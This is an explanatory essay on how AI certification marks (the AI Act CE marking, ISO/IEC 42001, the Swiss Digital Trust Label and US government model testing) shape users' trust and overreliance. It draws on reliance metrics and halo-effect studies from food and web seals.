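# How safety certification marks affect users' trust in AI systems and their overreliance on them

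## What a certification mark is, and what trust and overreliance mean

A certification mark is a visible sign that somebody has assessed a product, a process or an organisation against a stated standard. Such marks appear on appliances, food and websites, and vendors of artificial intelligence (AI) now display them too. They could help people who cannot inspect an AI system themselves to trust it about as much as it deserves. But they could also increase people's trust whether or not the system deserves it, so that people keep following it when it is wrong.

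A job applicant about to upload her CV to an employer's website might see a notice that software will screen the applications, next to a badge that says "trustworthy AI". She can go ahead or ask for a person to read her application. The badge would look the same to her whether an outside laboratory had measured how often the software turns away qualified people, an auditor had checked how the vendor stores personal data but not how the software ranks applicants, or the vendor had drawn the badge itself.

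### From standard to mark

What the applicant can infer from the mark depends on steps she does not see. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes these steps for products in general. The process starts with a standard, a document that lists requirements. Someone tests, inspects or audits the product to gather evidence. Someone then decides from that evidence whether the product meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a formal statement saying so, typically a certificate. The mark is the short public form of that statement. Later checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid, and a separate process, accreditation, examines whether the certifier is competent to make it.

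For the screening tool, a standard might limit how far rejection rates for equally qualified men and women may differ. A laboratory would run version 3.1 of the tool on several thousand old applications. The certifier would then read the laboratory's report, issue a certificate for version 3.1 and license the vendor to show the badge. The certificate's scope is the properties it covers and the version and use for which the laboratory assessed them, but the applicant sees only two words and a logo.

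A certification mark can fail its purpose if its standard is too narrow, even when everyone involved does honest work. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot settle that. AI adds a further difficulty because a system's accuracy is not a fixed property. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!* that accuracy on a predefined test set is a poor guide to accuracy on data of a different kind. For example, a tool that did well on applications from one country may do badly on those from another.

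The international standard for marks, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2021), states that the principal purpose of all such marks is to gain the confidence of the market. A mark can do this without making that confidence accurate. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC vocabulary, under which the assurance behind a mark is not in itself a legal guarantee, so the badge alone gives the applicant no claim if the tool wrongly rejects her.

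### Kinds of mark

A conformity mark, such as the European CE marking, is a mark that the law requires before a vendor can sell a product. Since every legally sold competing product must carry it too, it cannot help a buyer choose the better of two products. For many product groups, the manufacturer applies the CE marking based on its own assessment, without an outside assessor.

A voluntary third-party mark comes from a certifier that is independent of both vendor and buyer. BSI's *Conformity assessment. General requirements for third-party marks of conformity* (2009) defines it as a protected mark. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17030:2021* (2021) summarises the current edition of the same standard, which requires the mark's owner to defend it against unauthorised use and set rules for how vendors display it. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only third-party statements count as "certification",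 and a supplier's statement about its own product is a "declaration". Users rarely know this, and "certification mark" here covers both.

Self-declared marks rest on the supplier's declaration that the product meets a standard. The supplier may well have tested the product thoroughly, and StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* describes the supplier's own testing as the normal basis for a declaration. But the process involves no one without a stake in the result. A vendor that draws a badge with no standard behind it has not even made such a declaration, though the applicant cannot tell.

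Certificates for an organisation's management are easy to misread because they cover the company, not its product. An auditor checks whether the vendor has assigned responsibilities, keeps a record of risks and handles complaints. A company can do all of this well and still have a tool that ranks people badly.

A graded label has several levels, like the A to G scale on European refrigerators, while an ordinary mark is only present or absent. Grading is independent of the distinctions above, since any assessor, including the vendor, can issue a graded label.

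Certification marks are different from notices that an image or text was made with AI, although researchers and journalists often call both "AI labels". Such a notice is about where the content came from. It does not mean that anyone has assessed the content, or the system that produced it, against a standard of quality.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic systems. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Other studies, including *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a recent study of AI advice, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See call trust an attitude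 to distinguish it from behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as workload, time and self-confidence allow. The applicant's belief that an outside body checked the tool comes at the start of that sequence and clicking "upload" comes at the end, so she may hold the belief and still not upload.

To assess whether a user's trust is well placed, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, separate actual from perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is how well a system merits trust, and they treat it as relative to the person. Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, each want a skin-cancer classifier that is right at least 90% of the time. A classifier that is right in 95% of cases on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets that standard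 for the first person but not the second, though a single certification mark would be the same for both.

Perceived trustworthiness is how much the user believes the system deserves trust. Users can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they rely on cues. Schlicker and colleagues list a "trustworthy AI" label as one such cue, along with company logos, reported accuracy and the look of the interface. A cue improves the user's judgement only if it is related to the system's actual trustworthiness and the user can access it, notices it and gives it the right weight. With a certification mark, the certifier has already judged the system using its own cues, and its verdict, including any mistakes, becomes a cue for everyone who later relies on the mark.

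Calibration is how well a user's trust or reliance matches the system's performance. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A mark that is only present or absent seems weak on both, because the same badge appears beside correct and incorrect rankings.

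How much a certification mark helps depends on whether the system's errors follow a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, observe that if the errors are random and nobody can spot them, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the user or the system. A mark that certified accuracy could help a great deal in that case. If the errors have a pattern, the user does better by judging case by case, and a mark helps little unless it comes with information about where the system fails.

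### Reliance, overreliance and automation bias

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a decision to it. A job applicant relies on a screening tool when she lets it judge her, and a recruiter relies on it when he adopts its ranking. Overreliance is following the system when its advice is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in only about 40% of cases, whether or not it came with an explanation.

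Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a candidate with a low score even though the CV in front of him lists every qualification the job requires. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem, such as a forged licence, because the system did not flag it. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See recount, fits the second kind. The automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours.

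*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) treats automation bias and overreliance as the same thing. They are worth distinguishing because a recruiter can study a hard case closely and still agree with wrong advice. That recruiter has overrelied, but not because they failed to check.

Reliance also doesn't require trust. If the recruiter has 300 applications to get through by Friday, he might think the tool is crude and give it two out of seven on a trust questionnaire, yet still reject everyone below its cut-off because he has no time to do anything else. A researcher would need both his questionnaire answers and his decisions to see that he relies heavily on a tool he distrusts. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point with a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that taking the advice is still the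 best option.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that trust ratings are not enough to tell whether people rely on a system appropriately. An experiment in which a mark raises trust ratings therefore does not establish whether people follow the system more often, or whether they follow it in the right cases.

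### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with a system does not settle this, because a user may agree with correct advice simply from having had the same idea. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice coincide, since nobody can tell there whether the user relied on the system or on himself. Two measures cover the rest:

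- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the user was wrong and switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong and the advice was correct.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the user was right and kept the answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the user was right and the advice was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Suppose the recruiter judges whether each of 20 applicants meets a job's requirements, sees the tool's verdict, and judges again. He does this once when the tool has no certification mark and again, with 20 equivalent applications, when it has one. The numbers in this example are invented.

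| First answer | Tool's advice | Cases | Final answer right, no mark | Final answer right, mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 13 | 13 |

With the mark, relative AI reliance rises from 2/5 (0.40) to 4/5 (0.80), and relative self-reliance falls from 3/4 (0.75) to 1/4 (0.25). The recruiter accepts more good advice and more bad advice, and his agreement with the tool rises from 14 cases to 18. The gains and losses cancel, so he gets 13 of 20 right both times, and accuracy alone doesn't show the change. If he had scored 1 on both measures, he would have got 17 right, with mistakes only in the three cases where he and the tool were both wrong.

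This kind of trade-off appears in some experiments but not all. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. By contrast, when Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39%, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% against 69%). Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

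The measures are fairly new, and many studies don't report them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance, while 16 reported plain accuracy. The measures also require users to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, and a recruiter who opens a list that the tool has already ranked never does so. Reliance is even harder to measure when the output is written text. Ashktorab and colleagues watched 34 people write customer-support answers with a language model, and some of them kept their own correct answer and pasted the model's conflicting one after it, which doesn't count as either following or rejecting the advice.

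## What today's AI marks certify and what they leave out

A certification mark can improve the recruiter's decisions only if it carries some information about how often the screening tool is right or where it goes wrong. The main schemes of 2026 mostly examine other things. The European Union will require CE marking on high-risk AI systems, auditors certify companies under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, a Swiss foundation awards a Digital Trust Label to online services, and the US government tests some of the most capable models before release. The US tests come with no logo, but customers may still treat them as a mark. None of the four schemes shows users a figure for the system's accuracy.

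### CE marking under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest product rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and biometrics (recognising or sorting people by their faces, voices or other physical traits). The second is AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment.

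The vendor of a high-risk system must assess it against the EU AI Act's requirements or have an outside body do so. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the claim that the system complies, and attaches the CE marking.

No vendor has to do this yet. The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I to 2 August 2028, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the requirements for systems and the duties of vendors. The articles on assessment procedures and the marking itself have formally applied since August 2026, but the requirements an assessor would check are not yet binding. An AI-equipped medical device on sale in December 2026 may well carry a CE marking, but that marking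 concerns medical-device law. From August 2028, the CE marking on a new device will also cover the AI Act.

#### Who does the assessing

Under the EU AI Act, vendors assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, with no outside body involved, according to *Article 43*, the European Commission's annotated page of the Act's text. Hiring is one of the seven, and *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a compliance guide, lists the others as education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and critical infrastructure.

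This self-assessment is called "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, lists its steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks its design and development process. The same company therefore writes the documentation, assesses it and signs the result. Authorities can still demand the documentation later and fine a vendor whose system falls short. But a job applicant who sees a CE marking on a screening tool would be wrong to assume that an outside laboratory had tested it.

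Biometrics is the exception, because the vendor may have to go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body audits the vendor's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, and it can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the vendor's. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, whereas internal control produces no certificate that could expire.

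Products in the Annex I group follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying official standards. The European Union's amending regulation keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also applies standards covering all the AI requirements.

When a notified body takes part in an assessment, its identification number must follow the letters "CE", according to *Article 48*, the European Commission's page on the marking rule. A marking without a number means that the vendor assessed itself. For software, the marking may be digital, as long as people can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. A recruiter who knew to look for the number could tell the two kinds of assessment apart, though it seems unlikely that many will.

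#### What the assessment covers

The requirements behind the CE marking cover accuracy, as well as bias, robustness, resistance to attack, transparency and human oversight. But Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no number. The vendor decides what level is appropriate for the intended use and reports the tool's accuracy in the instructions it gives the employer. For hiring tools, the vendor must also upload the instructions to a public EU database, so a determined applicant could look the figure up. Two tools with very different error rates could both carry the mark if each vendor could defend its own level.

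Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, should eventually make the meaning of "appropriate" more definite. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, a system that follows a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity" once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal, which shifts the burden of proof from the vendor to the authorities. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and the quality of datasets.

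One of them, EN 18286, is finished. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. The first official standard behind the CE marking for AI therefore deals with how a vendor runs its organisation. How well a system must perform is still undecided. The European standards bodies' draft on *AI Risk Management* (2026) only went out for comment in May. The drafting has also been criticised for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November for more openness.

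Article 43 lets vendors of biometric systems choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards for the system's requirements. Those standards do not exist yet, so a vendor seeking assessment today would need a notified body. Once the standards are available, vendors that apply them can assess their own systems instead. Biometric systems with a CE marking may therefore receive less outside scrutiny in the future than they would today, although the assessment criteria will be clearer.

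#### Unmarked systems that are legal

A mark required by law normally appears on every competing product. AI marks will not do so for years, because systems on the market before the new rules apply can stay there without the mark until their design changes significantly. The European Union's amending regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that sells the first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 can still sell that tool in 2029 without a conformity assessment, while a rival tool released in January 2028 would need one.

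An employer comparing a marked tool with an unmarked one in 2029 might assume that the unmarked tool is illegal or that the marked one is more accurate. The employer could safely infer only when each tool went on the market and whether its design had changed since. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed.

### ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate for the company

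ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate will cover, and an outside certification body audits those.

An auditor of the screening tool's vendor would ask the usual questions about responsibilities, risks and complaints, and whether the company has assessed the tool's effects on applicants. The auditor may well also ask for records of accuracy tests. These would be used to check that the company plans, carries out and reviews such tests, but the standard contains no pass mark for their results. If the records showed that the tool turns away one in five qualified applicants, and that management had approved a plan to reduce this to one in six, they would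 count in the company's favour.

Certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. These intervals come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard that accredited certifiers of management systems must follow. Under the same standard, a company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. The company may state on the packaging that it has a certified management system if it names the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the product is certified.

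That rule is easy to apply to a cardboard box but much harder to apply to software. A badge in the footer of the vendor's website describes the company. But if the screening tool runs on the same website, the badge may appear directly below the button for uploading a CV, where an applicant would naturally connect it with the tool. Whether this "suggests" product conformity is a matter of judgement. The rule also binds only companies whose certifier follows the standard, and a company can buy a certificate from an unaccredited body.

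A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may find the EU AI Act's requirements easier to meet, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with them. The European Commission holds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard.

### The Swiss Digital Trust Label

The Swiss Digital Trust Label is closer to the badge on the job applicant's screen, because it applies to a particular online service and is meant for its end users. An auditing company checks the service against a public list of criteria, and the label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time. Doris Leuthard, president of the foundation that owns the label, compared it to an organic label and a nutrition table in *A label for digital responsibility*, the Swiss university EPFL's announcement of the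 launch. The insurer Swiss Re and the telecoms company Swisscom were among the first holders. Researchers have since used the label in an experiment on trust in AI.

The Digital Trust Label began with 35 criteria, and SGS, one of the auditing companies, gives that number on its page *Digital Trust Label Certification*. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), the version valid since June 2024, has 43, because its expert group added several with generative AI in mind. Fourteen of the 43 criteria concern security, nine data protection, thirteen reliability and seven fair user interaction.

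"Reliability" is probably the most misleading word. People usually call an adviser reliable when the advice tends to be right, but much of this group is about whether the service keeps running and treats its customers properly. The provider must test its backups, publish how long it will support the service, take payments securely and answer complaints in good time. A screening tool could meet all of these requirements and still rank applicants badly.

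Accuracy does appear in the catalogue, in three places:

- Criterion 34 requires the provider to tell users about the AI system's limitations, including contexts where it might not be reliable.
- Criterion 35 requires a policy for reviewing and updating the system to improve its reliability and accuracy.
- Criterion 42 requires mechanisms to assess robustness, resilience and accuracy, and lets the user ask for a person to review an output.

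None of the three sets a minimum level or requires the provider to publish what it measured. Vendors whose tools are right 70% and 95% of the time could both meet all three. Criterion 28 also requires a service to work "in strict accordance" with the description it gives its users. If that description said "90% accurate", an auditor would presumably have to check it, but the vendor writes the description and can leave the number out.

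Still, some of these criteria would help the applicant more than an accuracy figure. If the tool's errors follow a pattern, such as misreading foreign diplomas, she can learn from a plain warning when to ask for human review, which criterion 42 gives her the right to do. But she sees the warning only if she reads more than the badge. Criterion 38 bars interfaces designed to encourage overreliance, along with manipulative design and features that make software seem human. No criterion in the catalogue addresses the possibility that the label itself might make people rely on the service too much.

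### Government testing as an informal mark

Governments have begun to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before companies release them. In the United States, this started with agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. AI Law Wiki (2026) records new agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, CAISI's evaluators look for national security risks, partly in classified settings.

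An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second scheme. The order directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered. Participation is voluntary. The order states that the programme is not a licensing or preclearance system, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so taking part does not give a model legal approval.

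The White House finished the detailed framework at the beginning of August and decided not to publish it, though the order did not require it to be secret. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order made the benchmark and the threshold for covered models classified, but not the framework itself. Only the companies that may take part will know the details, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). By mid-August the administration had not said when testing would begin.

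PYMNTS, a news site for the payments industry, expects banks and other regulated companies to treat the tests as something close to a seal of inspection. It gives no example of a bank that has done so, but a bank that must justify its choice of supplier would find it convenient to write that the government had examined the model.

Such a sentence would mislead in two ways. First, the test may have little to do with how the bank uses the model. A cyber benchmark measures skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, because a model with those skills could be dangerous if misused. If the bank uses the model to answer customers' questions about mortgages, the benchmark result gives the bank almost no information about whether the model calculates an early-repayment fee correctly. Second, taking part in a test doesn't mean the model did well. Unless the unpublished terms forbid it,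 a developer could truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model without disclosing what the testers found.

The informal mark also lacks a public standard, which the other three have. Anyone can read the Swiss criteria or the AI Act, and can buy ISO/IEC 42001. Customers cannot find out what a model had to do in the US tests, so they have no way to correct a first impression. Keeping a cyber benchmark secret may serve the government better, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to suit it, but secrecy also makes the test less informative for everyone else.

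### When the model changes and the mark stays

Unlike a certified kettle, which is the same product a year later, an AI service may run on a different model within months of its assessment while its interface looks the same. The mark stays in place unless a rule removes it, and schemes differ considerably in whether they have such a rule.

The AI Act has the most explicit rule on when a changed system must be reassessed. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a notified body issued the certificate, the vendor must report relevant changes to that body, which decides whether they require a new assessment. Under internal control, which applies to hiring tools, the vendor makes that decision itself, at least until an authority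 disagrees, even though it would have to pay for the reassessment.

If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the vendor described in advance don't count as substantial, and the original assessment stands. Suppose a vendor states that its tool will retrain every month and that its accuracy will stay between 88% and 93%. If accuracy fell from 93% to 88%, the number of wrong verdicts per 1,000 applicants would rise from 70 to 120, with no new assessment and the same CE marking on the screen. The arrangement is reasonable, since nobody could repeat a full assessment every month, but a recruiter who had come to trust the tool at 93% would have no cue to become more careful.

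Many vendors also build on a model that another company supplies and may replace on its own schedule. The European Union's amended rules require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. A good contract would also require notice of model updates. Without it, the vendor might not know that its system has changed since it was assessed.

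An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid through any change of model because it doesn't refer to a particular model. At the next yearly visit, the auditor may check whether the company followed its own procedure for updates. The Swiss label's criteria require the provider to make the software version easy to find and to tell users about major changes in terms they can understand. Users would also need to know which version the auditors examined, but no criterion requires the provider to show it next to the current one.

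In the US tests, the released model may already differ from the one tested. If testers receive a model up to 30 days before release, the developer may still adjust it in that time, perhaps for good reasons such as fixing problems the testers found. The public does not know whether the framework requires a second test after such adjustments or after later updates.

If a mark were tied strictly to one version, a vendor that discovered a serious error would lose the mark by correcting it, so it might delay the fix. The AI Act's exemption for older systems already creates a similar incentive, because a vendor keeps the exemption only while it leaves the system's design largely unchanged. A vendor may therefore keep selling a tool with a known weakness, since repairing the tool would subject it to the full set of high-risk rules.

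The table sets out the four cases as they stand in December 2026.

| | CE marking under the AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | Swiss Digital Trust Label | US government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The vendor itself for most Annex III uses, including hiring; a notified body for some biometric systems and many regulated products | An outside certification body | An outside auditing company | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers |
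| What they examine | The AI system's documentation and the vendor's quality management; accuracy must be "appropriate" | How the company manages its work on AI | 43 criteria for the service, with no minimum accuracy | National security risks and advanced cyber capabilities |
| How long the result holds | No expiry under internal control; up to four years for a notified body's certificate on an Annex III system | Usually three years, with yearly audits | Three years, with two audits in that time | Not public |
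| What happens when the model changes | New assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after changes the vendor planned and documented | The certificate stays valid; auditors may review how the company handled the change | The provider must tell users about major changes; no criterion links the label to one model version | Not public |
| What a user might wrongly assume | That an outside laboratory tested the system, or that an unmarked system is illegal | That someone certified the product | That "reliability" means correct answers | That the government approved the model or found its answers accurate |

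## Why people read more into a mark than it certifies

A recruiter who sees the Swiss Digital Trust Label on a service can conclude that it met 43 criteria, but not that it ranks applicants well. In experiments with older marks on food, websites and medicines, people often infer properties that no certifier examined. Researchers explain this by signalling, low-effort processing and the halo effect. They disagree about whether these inferences are mistakes and who is most likely to make them.

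### Three explanations

Signalling theory starts from the fact that sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI certificates in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*. The developer knows how good the system is and can show users by obtaining a certificate. This works only if the certificate costs the vendor of a bad system more than the vendor of a good one. Suppose a mark for accuracy brings any vendor €100,000 in extra sales. The vendor of an accurate screening tool can pass the assessment for €60,000, while the vendor of an inaccurate one would first have to spend €150,000 on repairs. Only the first vendor will apply, so a recruiter who sees the mark can infer that the tool is accurate without knowing anything about the assessment.

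If the assessment covers only data protection, it may cost both vendors the same €60,000. Both will then apply, and the mark says nothing about accuracy. The truth probably lies somewhere in between, because companies that are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. Say that half of all screening tools are accurate, and that 60% of the accurate tools and 40% of the inaccurate ones carry a data-protection mark. The share of marked tools that are accurate is then

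(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

If certified products are somewhat more likely to be accurate, a recruiter who raises the estimated chance of accuracy from 50% to 60% after seeing the mark may be reasoning correctly, even though nobody assessed accuracy, while one who raises it to 90% has read too much into the mark. An experiment that finds people infer more from a mark than it certifies therefore shows an error only if the researchers also know how closely the certified and inferred properties go together in real products, which they seldom do.

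In the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, people handle a message either by weighing its arguments (the central route) or, with less effort, by relying on a simple cue (the peripheral route). A job applicant with twelve more forms to fill in that evening may see a badge, think "someone has checked this" and stop looking. She isn't thinking about the vendor's costs, and she may never have asked whether the tool is accurate. Tausch and colleagues point out that a label can also prompt careful thought, for instance if it shows a trade-off between two properties.

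*The Organic Halo Effect* (Besson, Durand and Zerhouni, 2025) describes the halo effect as a bias in which one salient characteristic of a thing influences how people judge its other characteristics, about which they have no relevant information. It can occur even when people infer nothing about the vendor and are paying attention. For example, an applicant who cares deeply about privacy would like a tool with a privacy seal, and because she likes it, she would also expect it to rank people fairly.

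These accounts lead to different predictions. If people treat marks as signals, they should infer an uncertified property most strongly when it really does tend to accompany the certified one. If they are saving effort, the people who examine products least should be the most affected. If the cause is a halo effect, it should be strongest among people who care most about the certified quality. Few of the experiments were designed to distinguish the three accounts, but some of the results fit one better than another.

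### Website seals and organic food

In the late 1990s the professional accounting bodies of the United States and Canada introduced WebTrust, a seal for online shops. An accountant examined the shop's business and security practices but not the goods it sold. The Journal of Accountancy warned that shoppers might wrongly assume the accountant guaranteed the quality of the goods. It called this an expectation gap, a term auditors already used for the difference between what the public thinks they check and what they do check.

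Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust Assurances*, tested this with 106 accounting students, who read a case about a company selling online. The seal covered the company's business and security practices, not its products, but it raised the students' opinion of the products without making them more confident about the practices. Perceived product quality also mattered most for their willingness to buy from a site with the seal, so any sales the seal brought in may have rested largely on a belief it did not justify.

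This is a small study of a single scenario. Still, accounting students should understand the limits of an accountant's report better than most shoppers do. Another computer experiment, *To Trust Or Not To Trust*, found that WebTrust made a website seem more trustworthy and that knowledge of the seal was a significant factor. But "trustworthy" could mean that the payment page is secure or that the goods are good, so this result is less informative about what people think the seal covers.

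Food gives a cleaner test because calories are easy to define and a production standard does not cover them. The psychologists Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz showed 114 students the nutrition label for either ordinary Oreo cookies or Oreos "made with organic flour and sugar". Both labels listed 160 calories per serving, and the instructions drew attention to the number. When asked whether the cookies had fewer or more calories than other brands, 38% of the students shown the organic cookies said fewer, against 12% of those shown the ordinary ones, according to the University of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss*. The students also considered it appropriate to eat the organic cookies more often.

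On the seven-point scale, where 4 meant about the same as other brands, the organic cookies averaged 3.94 and the ordinary ones 5.17. Students thought ordinary Oreos had more calories than other cookies, and that organic ones had about the same number, not fewer. Seeing the exact calorie count did not prevent this difference, since students could still decide for themselves whether 160 was a lot.

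The University Record's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie* reports that Schwarz and colleagues later found something similar for claims about fair labour practices. This is hard to explain as signalling, because how a cocoa farmer is paid has very little to do with the recipe, whereas a company that buys organic flour might conceivably also use less sugar. A halo effect seems more likely. Besson and colleagues cite several studies in which the organic effect was stronger among people with pro-environmental attitudes, as one would expect from a halo effect.

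Their own experiment makes the effect look less dependable. They showed 198 adults in France pictures of 20 dishes with nutritional values, labelled either all organic or all conventional. The organic label had no overall effect on calorie judgements, but it lowered them for rich dishes such as four-cheese pizza and raised them for light ones such as tomato soup, in both cases by a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also recommended eating the conventional dishes more often than the organic ones, the reverse of what the Michigan students had done.

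Besson and colleagues found that the label affected people who often read nutrition information but had almost no effect on people who rarely read it. They had expected frequent readers to be less affected. An earlier study had found just that, and 198 participants is a small sample for a pattern that depends on three variables at once. But if the result holds up, it counts against the idea that marks mainly mislead people who don't look carefully. A mark can only affect people who notice it, and careful readers notice more marks.

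Lanero, Vázquez and Sahelices-Pinto (2021), in *Halo Effect and Source Credibility in the Evaluation of Food Products*, looked at whether people confuse one certified property with another. They asked 412 business students in Spain about two official EU logos used on bananas from the Canary Islands. One was the organic logo, and the other was the Protected Geographical Indication, which certifies that a product comes from a particular region and has qualities connected with it, but has no ecological meaning. Students who found the origin logo more credible attributed more ecological qualities to the bananas (a standardised coefficient of 0.54 among students who had received no explanation of the logos). Lanero and colleagues suggest that people first infer that a product is good because a third party certified it, and then infer that it is good in every way.

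Their design can't show that the logo caused the belief. Every student rated both logos and nobody rated an unlabelled banana, so students who like Canary Island bananas may have given high ratings on every question. This weakness is common in the field. *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior*, a 2026 review, notes that the articles it covers mostly discuss the halo effect as a concept and rarely manipulate it in an experiment.

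### What people think official marks mean

The marks in those experiments were voluntary. People often misunderstand the basic meaning of official marks, even those they have seen for years.

Eurobarometer's *Consumer Empowerment* (2011), an EU-wide survey, asked people to match five logos with their meanings. Only about a quarter correctly matched the CE marking with "the product conforms to the relevant EU legislation". Among people familiar with the logo, 34% gave the right answer and 41% thought it meant that the product was made in the EU. Among those unfamiliar with it, 8% were right and 64% said they didn't know. People who knew the logo were therefore more likely to answer correctly, but also more likely to think it showed where the product was made. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to assume that a CE-marked screening tool comes from a European company, when a vendor anywhere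 can apply the marking if its product meets the rules.

People also take the CE marking as a sign of quality. In interviews for *Product Safety and Consumers*, a study for the British product safety regulator OPSS, participants widely saw the marking as a sign of trustworthiness and high product standards. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) states that it is not a quality label and that consumers cannot even assume a marked product is safe.

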